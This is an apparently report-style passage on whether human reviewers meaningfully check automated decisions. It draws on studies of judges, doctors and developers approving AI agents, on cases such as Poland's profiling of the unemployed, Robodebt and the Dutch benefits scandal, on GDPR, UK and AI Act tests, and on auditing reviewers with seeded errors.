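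A recommendation can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the harm a mistake does to the judge, who can share the blame with the algorithm. The Utah trial's results are consistent with this explanation. When the recommendation was release without cash bail, judges who saw it granted such a release in 28 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for judges who did not. But the judges who saw the recommendation also saw the scores, so the recommendation may not explain the whole increase.

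If fear of blame affects even judges, it probably affects a benefits officer more, because she can lose her job more easily. The courtroom evidence is reassuring about people who can disagree with little risk to their jobs, but it does not show that an officer with ninety files and a sceptical manager would disagree.

### Doctors' overrides and skills

Doctors also depart from standard advice, with mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that differences in patients' responses to treatment did not justify most departures. Many doctors did no better than chance. But they also cite research showing that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other people. Doctors presumably want the best treatment for their own families, so some departures may reflect expertise.

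Using a machine may change a doctor's skill, which these studies treat as fixed. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four clinics in Poland had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

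The doctors were experienced, so inexperience cannot explain the fall. If using the software caused it, a clinic could lose within months the ability to check its machine. Bainbridge worried about the next generation of operators, which would mean a much slower loss.

The design cannot establish that cause. The study had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced the software, so something else that changed over those months, such as a heavier workload, could have lowered detection. The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas to find, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive on days without it rather than less skilled. Attention might return within a few weeks of working unaided, while a lost skill would need retraining. A better study would introduce the software in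 randomly chosen clinics, then test doctors from both groups of clinics on the same recordings.

If reviewers' skill or attention can fade in this way, a benefits agency needs to measure every year or so how many errors its officers catch, even if the system and the workload have not changed.

### Approving a software agent's requests

Software developers now review the actions of AI agents in a similar way. These agents are programs that use language models to carry out a task in many steps. An agent asked to fix a bug in a website might read the code, edit several files, install a program and run tests. Many agents stop to ask for permission before some of these steps, which puts the developer in the loop, at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

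The number of requests makes oversight difficult. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), people who repeatedly approve an agent's prompts develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. An agent also produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. The developer is both the agent's user and its overseer, and she has her own work to finish at the same time.

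A high approval rate does not by itself prove that a developer has stopped paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day and two of them are harmful. A developer who reads everything and refuses only those two approves 99 per cent, while one who clicks "approve" without looking approves 100 per cent. Their approval rates differ by only one percentage point, although the first developer's oversight was perfect and the second provided none. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

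Mitchell and colleagues describe shortcuts that experienced developers take when supervising coding agents. Some assume that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts are often sensible, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault. Developers can also become so unfamiliar with the code that they have trouble fixing even simple problems.

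More broadly, they claim that this kind of oversight wears down the skills it requires. A developer who lets an agent write most of her code gets less practice in reading code, looking for evidence and considering alternatives, all of which she needs to notice when the agent is wrong. People who learn a task with an agent from the beginning may never acquire these skills. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop through training. For example, if a company trains its next model on users' approvals, careless approvals could teach the model that harmful steps are acceptable.

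This is a position paper and does not report a new experiment. Its argument is plausible, and the colonoscopy results fit it. But some of its support comes from developers' own accounts of their work, and some from studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a language model. Those studies do not measure how many of an agent's errors the same developers catch before and after a year of supervising it. A developer who reviews a lot of code from agents could even get better at recognising their typical mistakes while getting worse at writing code herself.

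Mitchell and colleagues still support oversight. They want companies that build agents to add deliberate pauses at important steps and to help users regain an understanding of what the agent has done. They also want organisations that use agents to train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them, and give them work that preserves their skills. A software team could have each developer spend one day a week coding without an agent. The team would lose some of the time the agent saves, and it would still have to test whether one day is enough.

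## Case reports from public administration

Inquiries, audits and field research can follow officials for years under real caseloads, which short experiments cannot do. They usually begin because something has gone wrong, so they can show how review turns into rubber-stamping but not how often it does.

### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

In 2014, at the direction of the Polish labour ministry, job centres in almost 350 towns and cities began sorting unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". Software chose each person's profile using the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from records the office already held, such as age, sex, education and time out of work. A counsellor asked the client the other sixteen questions and ticked the closest answers on fixed lists. The software assigned points to the answers, combined the points into scores for "distance from the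 labour market" and "job readiness", and compared the scores with cut-off values.

The profile determined what help a person could apply for. The first profile was for people likely to find work soon, and offered a few kinds of help, such as money to start a business. The second gave access to the widest range of services. About one in three unemployed people were in the third profile. They could not use any of the regular programmes, and job centres hardly ever ran the optional ones meant for them. At one office, counsellors saw some clients in the second profile every week and some in the third only twice a year.

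Counsellors could change the profile, but rarely did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that counsellors altered 0.58 per cent of profiles, although 49.3 per cent of counsellors had done so at least once. The average counsellor had 234 clients in 2014. If she profiled each of them once, a rate of 0.58 per cent means about 1.4 changes per counsellor, or just under three for each counsellor who ever made one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, put corrections at below 4 per cent.

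Lack of time discouraged counsellors from changing the software's profiles. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. Changing a profile also took more work than accepting it. The counsellor was supposed to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, having to enter a corrected figure was enough to discourage corrections, even though nobody was monitoring the participants.

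The ministry gave counsellors little guidance on when to disagree. Its handbook said they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between the client's attitude and answers, which encouraged them to look for dishonest clients more than for software mistakes. It also advised them to hide the questionnaire from clients, in case people gave false answers to get a better profile. Clients therefore could not point out that a counsellor had ticked the wrong box. They also had no right to appeal against the profile, and some clients the researchers interviewed did not know they had one.

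Counsellors used their judgement mostly before the software calculated anything. One question was about what made it difficult for the client to take up work, and its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" if employers were rejecting a homeless client for having no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also reports that counsellors worked around the system without openly correcting it. None of this appears in the override rate, so it understates how much counsellors influenced the results.

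Managers encouraged staff to use discretion when it improved their figures. Job centres that got more people into work received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. In exceptional cases, the law let them offer people in the first profile services meant for the second. One manager told staff to use this exception for motivated clients who were almost certain to complete a course, and called it "picking raisins". Job centres received no such reward for moving someone out of the third profile when the software had misjudged her.

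Counsellors could move a client to another profile, but they could not correct the formula, which did not measure what people needed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had adjusted it to put 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others, partly for economic reasons. The ministry had not estimated anyone's chances of finding work. The results also missed the target, since AlgorithmWatch gives the official share in the first profile as only 2 to 5 per cent. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the data were unreliable and that the ministry had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance.

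Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be assigned to the third profile. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, but on the narrow ground that parliament, not a minister, had to decide which personal data the system could use. The government then abolished it by December 2019, though not because the counsellors' review was weak.

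In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) groups the influences on Polish counsellors under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. She argues that earlier research focused too much on the limits of people's thinking. The details support her, because a course on automation bias would not have lengthened the interviews or removed the warning from the screen.

### What a low override rate can mean

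It is tempting to treat 0.58 per cent as proof that the counsellors were rubber-stamping. But the same rate could come from careful reviewers of an excellent system. In the terms of the review model, where *a* is the machine's accuracy and *h* and *f* are the shares of wrong and right outputs that the reviewer overrides,

override rate = (1 − a)h + af

The override rate alone is not enough to determine three unknown numbers. The two imaginary offices below each review 10,000 cases and have an override rate of 0.58 per cent.

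| | Accurate system, careful reviewers | Poor system, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 50 | 2,000 |
| Errors corrected | 48 | 40 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 10 | 18 |
| Total overrides | 58 | 58 |
| Errors left after review | 12 | 1,978 |

The override rate becomes informative once someone has measured the machine's errors separately. Reviewers who made 58 overrides can have corrected at most 58 errors, so if an audit finds that the machine made 2,000, they corrected no more than 2.9 per cent of them. An agency can also place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and count how many its reviewers catch.

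Neither method would have been easy in Poland, because nobody had established which profile was right for anyone, but a change to the formula in 2015 offers an indirect check. The ministry adjusted it to produce profile shares of 15, 70 and 15 per cent, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed. Since nothing about those people had changed, a counsellor who applied a steady standard would have disagreed with at least one of the two profiles in each case. If she acted on her disagreements, her override rates before and after the change should add up to at least 10 per cent. The recorded rates, 0.58 per cent early on and less than 4 per cent in the later account, add up to less than 5 per cent.

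That suggests counsellors accepted many profiles they would not have chosen themselves. *Human in the Loop* (2025), the Austrian Academy of Sciences' announcement of a seminar by Sztandar-Sztanderska, also describes evidence that staff relied too much on the algorithm. The calculation is rough, though, because a borderline client may suit two profiles equally well, and a counsellor who steered the answers to get the profile she wanted had no need to override it.

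A high rate would not have settled the question either, because most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made outcomes worse when they overrode the algorithm.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme at first took the official out of the process entirely. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover welfare overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11, and ran it from 2015 to 2019. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which assumes that a person earned their income evenly over a period such as a year.

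Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight for which she reported no income. The tax record and her reports are both correct, but the resulting debt is false. The formula in the housing case also goes wrong because it treats uneven pay as steady.

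According to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the department's use of averaging did not produce accurate results and was unlawful. Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. That is an average of at most about $4,300 each.

The Commission reported in 2023 that debts based on incorrect or wrongly applied data were "issued with no review" (quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*). It also described the software as a set of rigid business rules that could take only predefined actions on the data it received, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The first person to check a calculation could therefore be the person who supposedly owed the debt. In Poland, a counsellor at least met the client before the software produced a result.

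The scale of the scheme depended on removing that work. By the end of 2016 the department was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. As an illustration, if an officer spent half an hour on each case, reading payslips or telephoning an employer, 20,000 cases a week would occupy about 270 full-time staff. Their cost would have been small compared with the $1.73 billion in debts that the government had no right to collect.

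The Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, and said a trustworthy system needs human agency at its centre. But adding a person might not have been enough. An officer who checked only whether the software had divided the income correctly would have approved the false debt in the example, because the division is right. To catch the error, the officer would have needed the woman's payslips for each fortnight, and permission to drop the debt when they contradicted the average. The Commission's criticism makes most sense as a demand for somebody to investigate the debt rather than just sign it off.

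People inside and outside government saw the problem while the scheme was running. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* says the evidence to the Commission showed that many people recognised the flaws but failed to challenge the system's outputs. It suggests that automation bias and discomfort with uncertainty partly explain this. Another cause the Commission mentioned, the suppression of concerns, fits these people better, because someone who already knows an output is wrong is not trusting the machine too much.

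Families received debt notices at Christmas, and mothers told the Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving one. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts, but the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

### Tribunal members who caught the error

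Some of Robodebt's reviewers did their job well. People who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and members at its first level rejected the use of income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Several oversight agencies also held inquiries, but the scheme continued despite these and the tribunal decisions.

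Tribunal members had several advantages over the Polish counsellors. They did not work for the department that ran the scheme, so they had no reason to fear its managers. They heard from the person who disputed the debt, and they had to decide whether the debt was lawful, not just whether the calculation looked plausible. They could also cancel the debt they were reviewing.

The tribunal members could not cancel the next debt, though. If averaging was unlawful in one case because it ignored when the person had earned the money, it was unlawful in many others, but the department could lose that case and keep sending notices to people who never appealed. The tribunal members caught errors that mattered in the cases that reached them, but their decisions did little for the more than 400,000 people affected until somebody stopped the scheme. The share of false debts brought before the tribunal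 that its members caught is also unknown, so the documented successes can't be used to estimate *h*.

The published cases probably make reviewers look less useful than they are on average, although nobody knows by how much. Robodebt's tribunals are on record because the scheme became a scandal. If another agency had used the same averaging formula only to select cases, and its officers had phoned employers and dropped most of the debts before sending any notices, no royal commission would have investigated it. The only record of the officers' work might be a high override rate in an internal report.

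### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. It used a risk score to pick out applications that were likely to contain errors, and officials manually checked those with high scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

A reviewer who knows why an application scored highly knows what to check. One application might score highly because the parents claim more hours of childcare than they work, which an official could check against their employment contracts. Another might score highly because of the applicant's nationality, which has no bearing on whether the claim is valid. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality as an indicator in this system was unlawful and discriminatory.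 An official who saw only that a file was "high risk" could not tell these two applications apart, and so would not have known to object to the use of nationality.

Checking a file without a reason can also make a bad score look good. Suppose 30 per cent of parents have a missing signature or receipt in their papers. If officials go through 1,000 flagged files, they will find about 300 with something wrong, even if the computer picked the files at random. They may take this as proof that the score works. To test the score, the agency would have to give its officials an equal number of unflagged files, without telling them which were which, and compare the results.

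The tax authority at the time treated the benefit as all or nothing. Parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, which could ruin them. The country's highest administrative court supported this reading of the law until October 2019. The official reviewing the file did not know what had made it suspicious. Telling her the reasons for the score would have fixed that weakness in the review, but the rules would still have called for a disproportionate penalty if she found a minor fault.

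The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud or pursued them for large repayments. A parliamentary committee published its findings as *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

### Durham's officers and an Australian system from 2026

Police in Durham, in the north of England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in 2017. It rated a suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. An officer then decided what to do, including whether to charge the suspect or send them to a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. The EDPS reports that officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation, and calls this a classic case of automation bias.

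The evidence it gives does not establish this. "Frequently" does not give a rate of agreement, and even a high rate would not show that the tool had changed the officers' minds. In the Wisconsin bail trial, judges often agreed with recommendations they had not seen. Measuring HART's influence would require a similar trial, and showing that officers deferred to it too much would also require counting how often they followed it when it was wrong. The EDPS itself reports only concerns that officers *might* rely on HART excessively. Of the cases here, this one has the weakest evidence that review had become a formality.

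The EDPS concludes from such cases that, as a precaution, an agency whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself, and build its safeguards accordingly. The advantage is that nobody first has to prove what the officers were thinking.

A more recent arrangement in Australia openly leaves the final decision to a machine. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes an automated system that makes decisions about vulnerable people. Someone who disagrees with a decision can request a review within the department or by the Administrative Review Tribunal, but the reviewer can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. The article reports expert warnings about inaccurate results, but it argues against the system and gives no count of the errors.

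A new assessment can correct a wrong entry, such as a misread payslip, but not a wrong rule. If the same arrangement applied to the warehouse worker's claim for housing benefit, the tribunal could order the agency to reassess her income, and the system would again multiply December's pay by twelve. The tribunal members in Robodebt cases could at least cancel the debt in front of them. According to UTS (2023), the Australian government accepted the Royal Commission's recommendations for a legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor automated decisions. The New Daily complains that nothing had changed more than two years after the Commission made these recommendations.

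### Why careful reviewers could not repair these systems

In most of these cases, hiring more people to give reviewers more time would have achieved little by itself, although lack of time is the most obvious cause of poor review and the easiest for an agency to fix.

| Reviewers | Main obstacles | What more time alone would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Polish counsellors | Five-minute interviews, recorded overrides, a formula fitted to quotas | Fuller answers, scored by the same formula |
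| Robodebt staff at the outset | No review before the notice went out | Nothing |
| Robodebt tribunal members | Power over only one debt at a time | More debts cancelled, but the same rule for everyone else |
| Dutch benefits officials | No reason given for the score, all-or-nothing repayment | More missing receipts found |
| Australian reviewers in 2026 | Power only to order a new assessment | Nothing, if the rule is wrong |

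HART is not in the table because the EDPS does not identify what, if anything, kept Durham's officers from disagreeing.

An agency that fixes only the first of these obstacles it notices may see no improvement, because the others remain, and wrongly conclude that review is useless. If the Polish ministry had doubled the length of the interview, counsellors could have asked every question properly and discovered that a client was homeless, but they would still have had no box to tick for it. If the ministry had added a box, the points might have put him in the third profile, which offered almost no help. And if a counsellor had moved him to the second, he would have competed for places on programmes that had reached fewer than 13 of every 100 registered unemployed people in 2011.

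Even expert reviewers can lack the authority to change an automated decision. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set school-leaving grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Incentives explain why people with some authority did not use it. A Polish counsellor who accepted a wrong profile did not have to explain anything, but changing it left a record with her name on it. An agency needs to record overrides to learn from them. The problem was that the ministry recorded and questioned only disagreement. Blaming the counsellor for the result would have been unfair and would have made her a moral crumple zone.

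A faulty rule is the hardest problem for a reviewer to correct, because she sees one file at a time and a single override looks like an exception. Only somebody who sees many overrides together can tell that averaging fails whenever people's earnings are uneven, or that a questionnaire has no answer that fits homeless clients. The tribunal decisions on Robodebt contained evidence of the averaging problem years before the scheme ended. An agency could use such evidence by grouping overrides and lost appeals by reason, and by giving somebody outside the programme the power to suspend a rule when the same reason keeps coming up.

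## Legal tests of human involvement and how to audit it

European law gives people extra protection when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. An agency could try to avoid these protections by having an officer click "approve" on every file, so lawmakers and regulators have had to define when a person's involvement is enough that the computer no longer counts as deciding alone. Their tests mostly concern the officer's powers and conduct. They don't establish whether she makes the decisions more accurate, which an agency can learn only by measuring.

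### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the principle to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. The EU's current rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018 and restricts solely automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so the housing case would qualify if no person had a real part in it.

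Article 22 allows such decisions when a contract makes them necessary, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency will usually need the legal authorisation. Under a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

In 2017, European data protection authorities issued guidelines explaining the word "solely" in Article 22. Human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", so refusals still fall under the article if an officer rubber-stamps every one. The authorities also read the article as a prohibition, which protects people whether or not they object. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change this reading, but his October 2026 account still describes the original restriction and its three exceptions.

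In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to companies that only supply a score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose scores banks use when they decide on loans. The court held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if the housing agency bought an eligibility score from a contractor and its officers nearly always followed it, the contractor might be the one making an automated decision, even though an officer signs every letter.

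It can be hard to show that someone draws strongly on a score. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of influence, since judges in the Wisconsin bail trial often agreed with recommendations they had never seen. An agency could learn more by giving officers copies of the same file with different scores and counting how often their decisions change.

The Court of Justice also strengthened the claimant's position in February 2025. According to Rijo, it ruled that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An organisation that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer.

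Uber received the largest fine so far under Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber's system suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed accounts whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that the suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent closures (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

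Even if Uber is right about the permanent closures, a suspension stops a driver from working before anyone has reviewed the case. A driver whose account the system blocks on Wednesday loses a day's fares even if a careful review restores the account on Thursday.

### The United Kingdom's new test

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may generally make such decisions if they provide safeguards. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, and these rules could affect a housing claim that mentions a disability.

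The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. It also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful. A future government could therefore decide that a brief check by an officer is enough.

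The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a detailed draft interpretation on 31 March 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported in August that the ICO planned to publish the final guidance that summer. A separate code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming.

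Five criteria appear in the draft chapter, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand how the system works and where it fails;
- take into account the data and other factors behind the decision.

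The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because a decision that nobody checked had no human involvement. The reviewer must also be involved before the decision takes effect. In the ICO's example of sufficient human involvement, an employer's clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning.

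The ICO does not count designing a system as involvement in its decisions, because design happens before there is a case whose outcome the designer could change. Huq doubted that it matters morally whether people contribute before or after the system classifies someone. The ICO does not count data entry either. A Polish counsellor who asked the questions and ticked the answers would fail the British test unless she also had a real chance to change the resulting profile.

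The draft may not cover simple formulas. The ICO does not treat a system's output as a decision if the system only applies a rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The housing agency could argue that multiplying the latest month's pay by twelve is such a rule. The argument is probably wrong, because the system uses the claimant's data to estimate her yearly income and then refuses her a benefit. But the boundary is unclear, and the Robodebt scheme showed how much harm a fixed formula can do.

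Parliament set a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision therefore isn't entirely automated if an official had the opportunity to reject it, even if she approves everything without reading it.

The amended *Data Protection Act 2018* lets the police make a solely automated decision without telling the person affected if, for example, telling a suspect would obstruct an investigation. The police must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, but the suspect has no chance to tell the reviewer anything.

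### The AI Act and two American states

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many used to decide on public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the article's term for their tendency to rely too much on the output.

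That awareness may not help much. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people who had received a warning still followed the biased model as often as others followed the fair one. A company could comply by putting a notice on the screen without giving the officer more time or information.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the main list of high-risk uses. It adds that a system can be high-risk under the AI Act even if a person formally makes the final decision.

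California and Arizona require human review when a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment it considers medically unnecessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, requires a licensed clinician to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, taking into account the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

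In both states, the requirement applies mainly to decisions against the patient. An insurer can let a computer approve treatment, which leaves its clinicians fewer cases to read. The same rule would suit a benefits office that considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a mistaken payment, but the office would not learn from it how many mistaken payments the system makes.

The tests differ in how they treat an officer who has full authority but approves every output unread.

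| Rule | What it requires | Does her approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | More than a token review | No |
| UK, Article 22A | Meaningful human involvement | No |
| UK intelligence services | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can oversee effectively | Possibly, because the duty concerns how the maker designs the system |
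| Arizona's law on insurance denials | Individual review with independent judgement | No |

### What the British regulator found among employers

In practice, organisations often mistake automated decision-making for decision support. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Its *Recruitment rewired* reports as its main finding that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, though many of them did not think so. The ICO's *Key findings* explains that some may have classed tools that were making decisions as decision support. As a result, they had not put in place the safeguards the law requires.

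The problem was most visible when employers rejected people. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs and gives the eligible applicants an automated assessment. Suppose all 10,000 are eligible, and a manager reads the 500 applications with the highest scores and rejects the other 9,500 with one click. Reading the rejected applications for five minutes each would have taken about 790 hours. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* distinguishes candidates whose responses a person has considered, like the 500 here, from those eliminated by a low score alone, even though a manager clicked the button.

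The ICO did not audit the employers or say how many of them had this problem. The employers volunteered to talk, so they may have been more confident of their compliance than others, in which case the problem could be more common elsewhere. The ICO did not examine outcomes, so nobody knows how many of the rejected candidates a careful recruiter would have kept.

The finding casts doubt on organisations' self-reports. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84 per cent of organisations that use AI said they checked its outputs, and 67 per cent reported significant checking. In another survey, only 1 per cent of businesses that handle digital personal data said they used automated decision-making. The ICO suggests that this figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement. Its recruitment report suggests another explanation,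 that organisations wrongly count their systems as having a human in the loop.

An employer can respond by adding real review or by accepting that the decision is automated and providing the safeguards. One safeguard is human intervention, the ICO's term for a review that the affected person requests after the decision. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the reviewer needs all the data the system used and must consider any new evidence from the person. The organisation normally has one month to respond. If reviewers often change challenged decisions, the ICO advises checking the system for faults. The department behind Robodebt failed to do this after losing at the tribunal.

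### Checking the conditions for review

An audit can begin by checking whether officers are able to review decisions at all. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the means to intervene, the relevant information, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Control over her own actions requires more than formal authority, because an officer who is exhausted or afraid of her manager may have the right to override a decision but be unable to use it.

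In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include people only as a rubber stamp. His criteria for detecting it are more concrete, and include the person's time for each case, qualifications, support, liability for mistakes, and authority to change the result. An auditor at the housing agency could combine the two lists.

| Condition | What the auditor does | Sign of failure |
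|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | Approves one test case and overrides another, and times both | Approving takes one click, while overriding takes twelve minutes |
| Information | Looks for the payslips and the calculation on the officer's screen | The screen shows only a yearly total |
| Control over her actions | Compares the workload with the time a review takes, and reads the appraisals of officers who overrode often | Managers question overrides but never approvals |
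| Fitting intentions | Examines bonuses and targets, and asks officers what they think the review is for | Pay depends on the number of files closed |

An auditor can easily check whether officers have enough time to review each decision. Suppose the agency makes 3,000 decisions a day and a proper review takes 12 minutes. That is 600 hours of work, so if each officer can review for six hours a day, the agency needs 100 officers. If it has only 30, they have 3.6 minutes per case, and the auditor can report a problem without testing anyone's judgement.

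The agency could instead have the 30 officers review 900 cases properly. Under the ICO's draft, the other 2,100 would be solely automated decisions, and the agency would have to provide the safeguards for them. This is still better than 3,000 nominal reviews, because the claimants in those 2,100 cases would at least know that no person had decided their case.

In May 2026, the EDPS published a longer list for EU institutions, its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight work, and the authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. The EDPS does not offer it as a test of legal compliance. The EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in use, which is close to Green's objection to oversight rules. A housing system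 that gets 300 of its 3,000 daily decisions wrong arguably fails that standard regardless of how well its officers perform.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

The auditor also has to measure how often officers override wrong outputs and how often they override right ones, because good conditions do not guarantee good reviews. The EDPS recommends planting errors deliberately, which it calls "anomaly injections", when an agency can do so without harming anyone or disrupting the officers' work. The housing agency should therefore use invented claimants or make sure that no letter goes out. If officers normally telephone claimants, someone on the audit team has to answer the calls to invented ones.

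Suppose the auditor prepares 600 cases, 200 with wrong outputs and 400 with correct ones. Each officer receives six of them among her usual files. Two senior officers have already used the complete records to agree on the right answer to each case.

| | Cases | Overridden | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | 200 | 120 | 60% | 53 to 67% |
| Correct outputs | 400 | 20 | 5% | 3 to 7% |

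The ranges come from the usual approximation for a rate *p* measured in *n* cases:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the seeded errors this is about 7 percentage points either way, and for the correct outputs about 2.

The officers appear to be twelve times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Under the review condition, this ratio must exceed 9 for review to improve a system that is 90 per cent accurate. The uncertainty range for the ratio is about 8 to 19, which includes 9, so we cannot tell from the audit whether the officers help.

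Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 mistaken overrides, which could easily have been 15 or 25, so adding more seeded errors would not solve the problem. At the same rates, the auditor would need about 1,100 correct outputs instead of 400 to show that the ratio is above 9. The additional 700 reviews would take 140 hours, or 84 minutes for each of the 100 officers.

The threshold of 9 is uncertain too, because the agency has to estimate the system's accuracy. If senior officers check 400 of its outputs and find 40 wrong, its accuracy is 90 per cent, give or take about 3 points, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 7 to 13.

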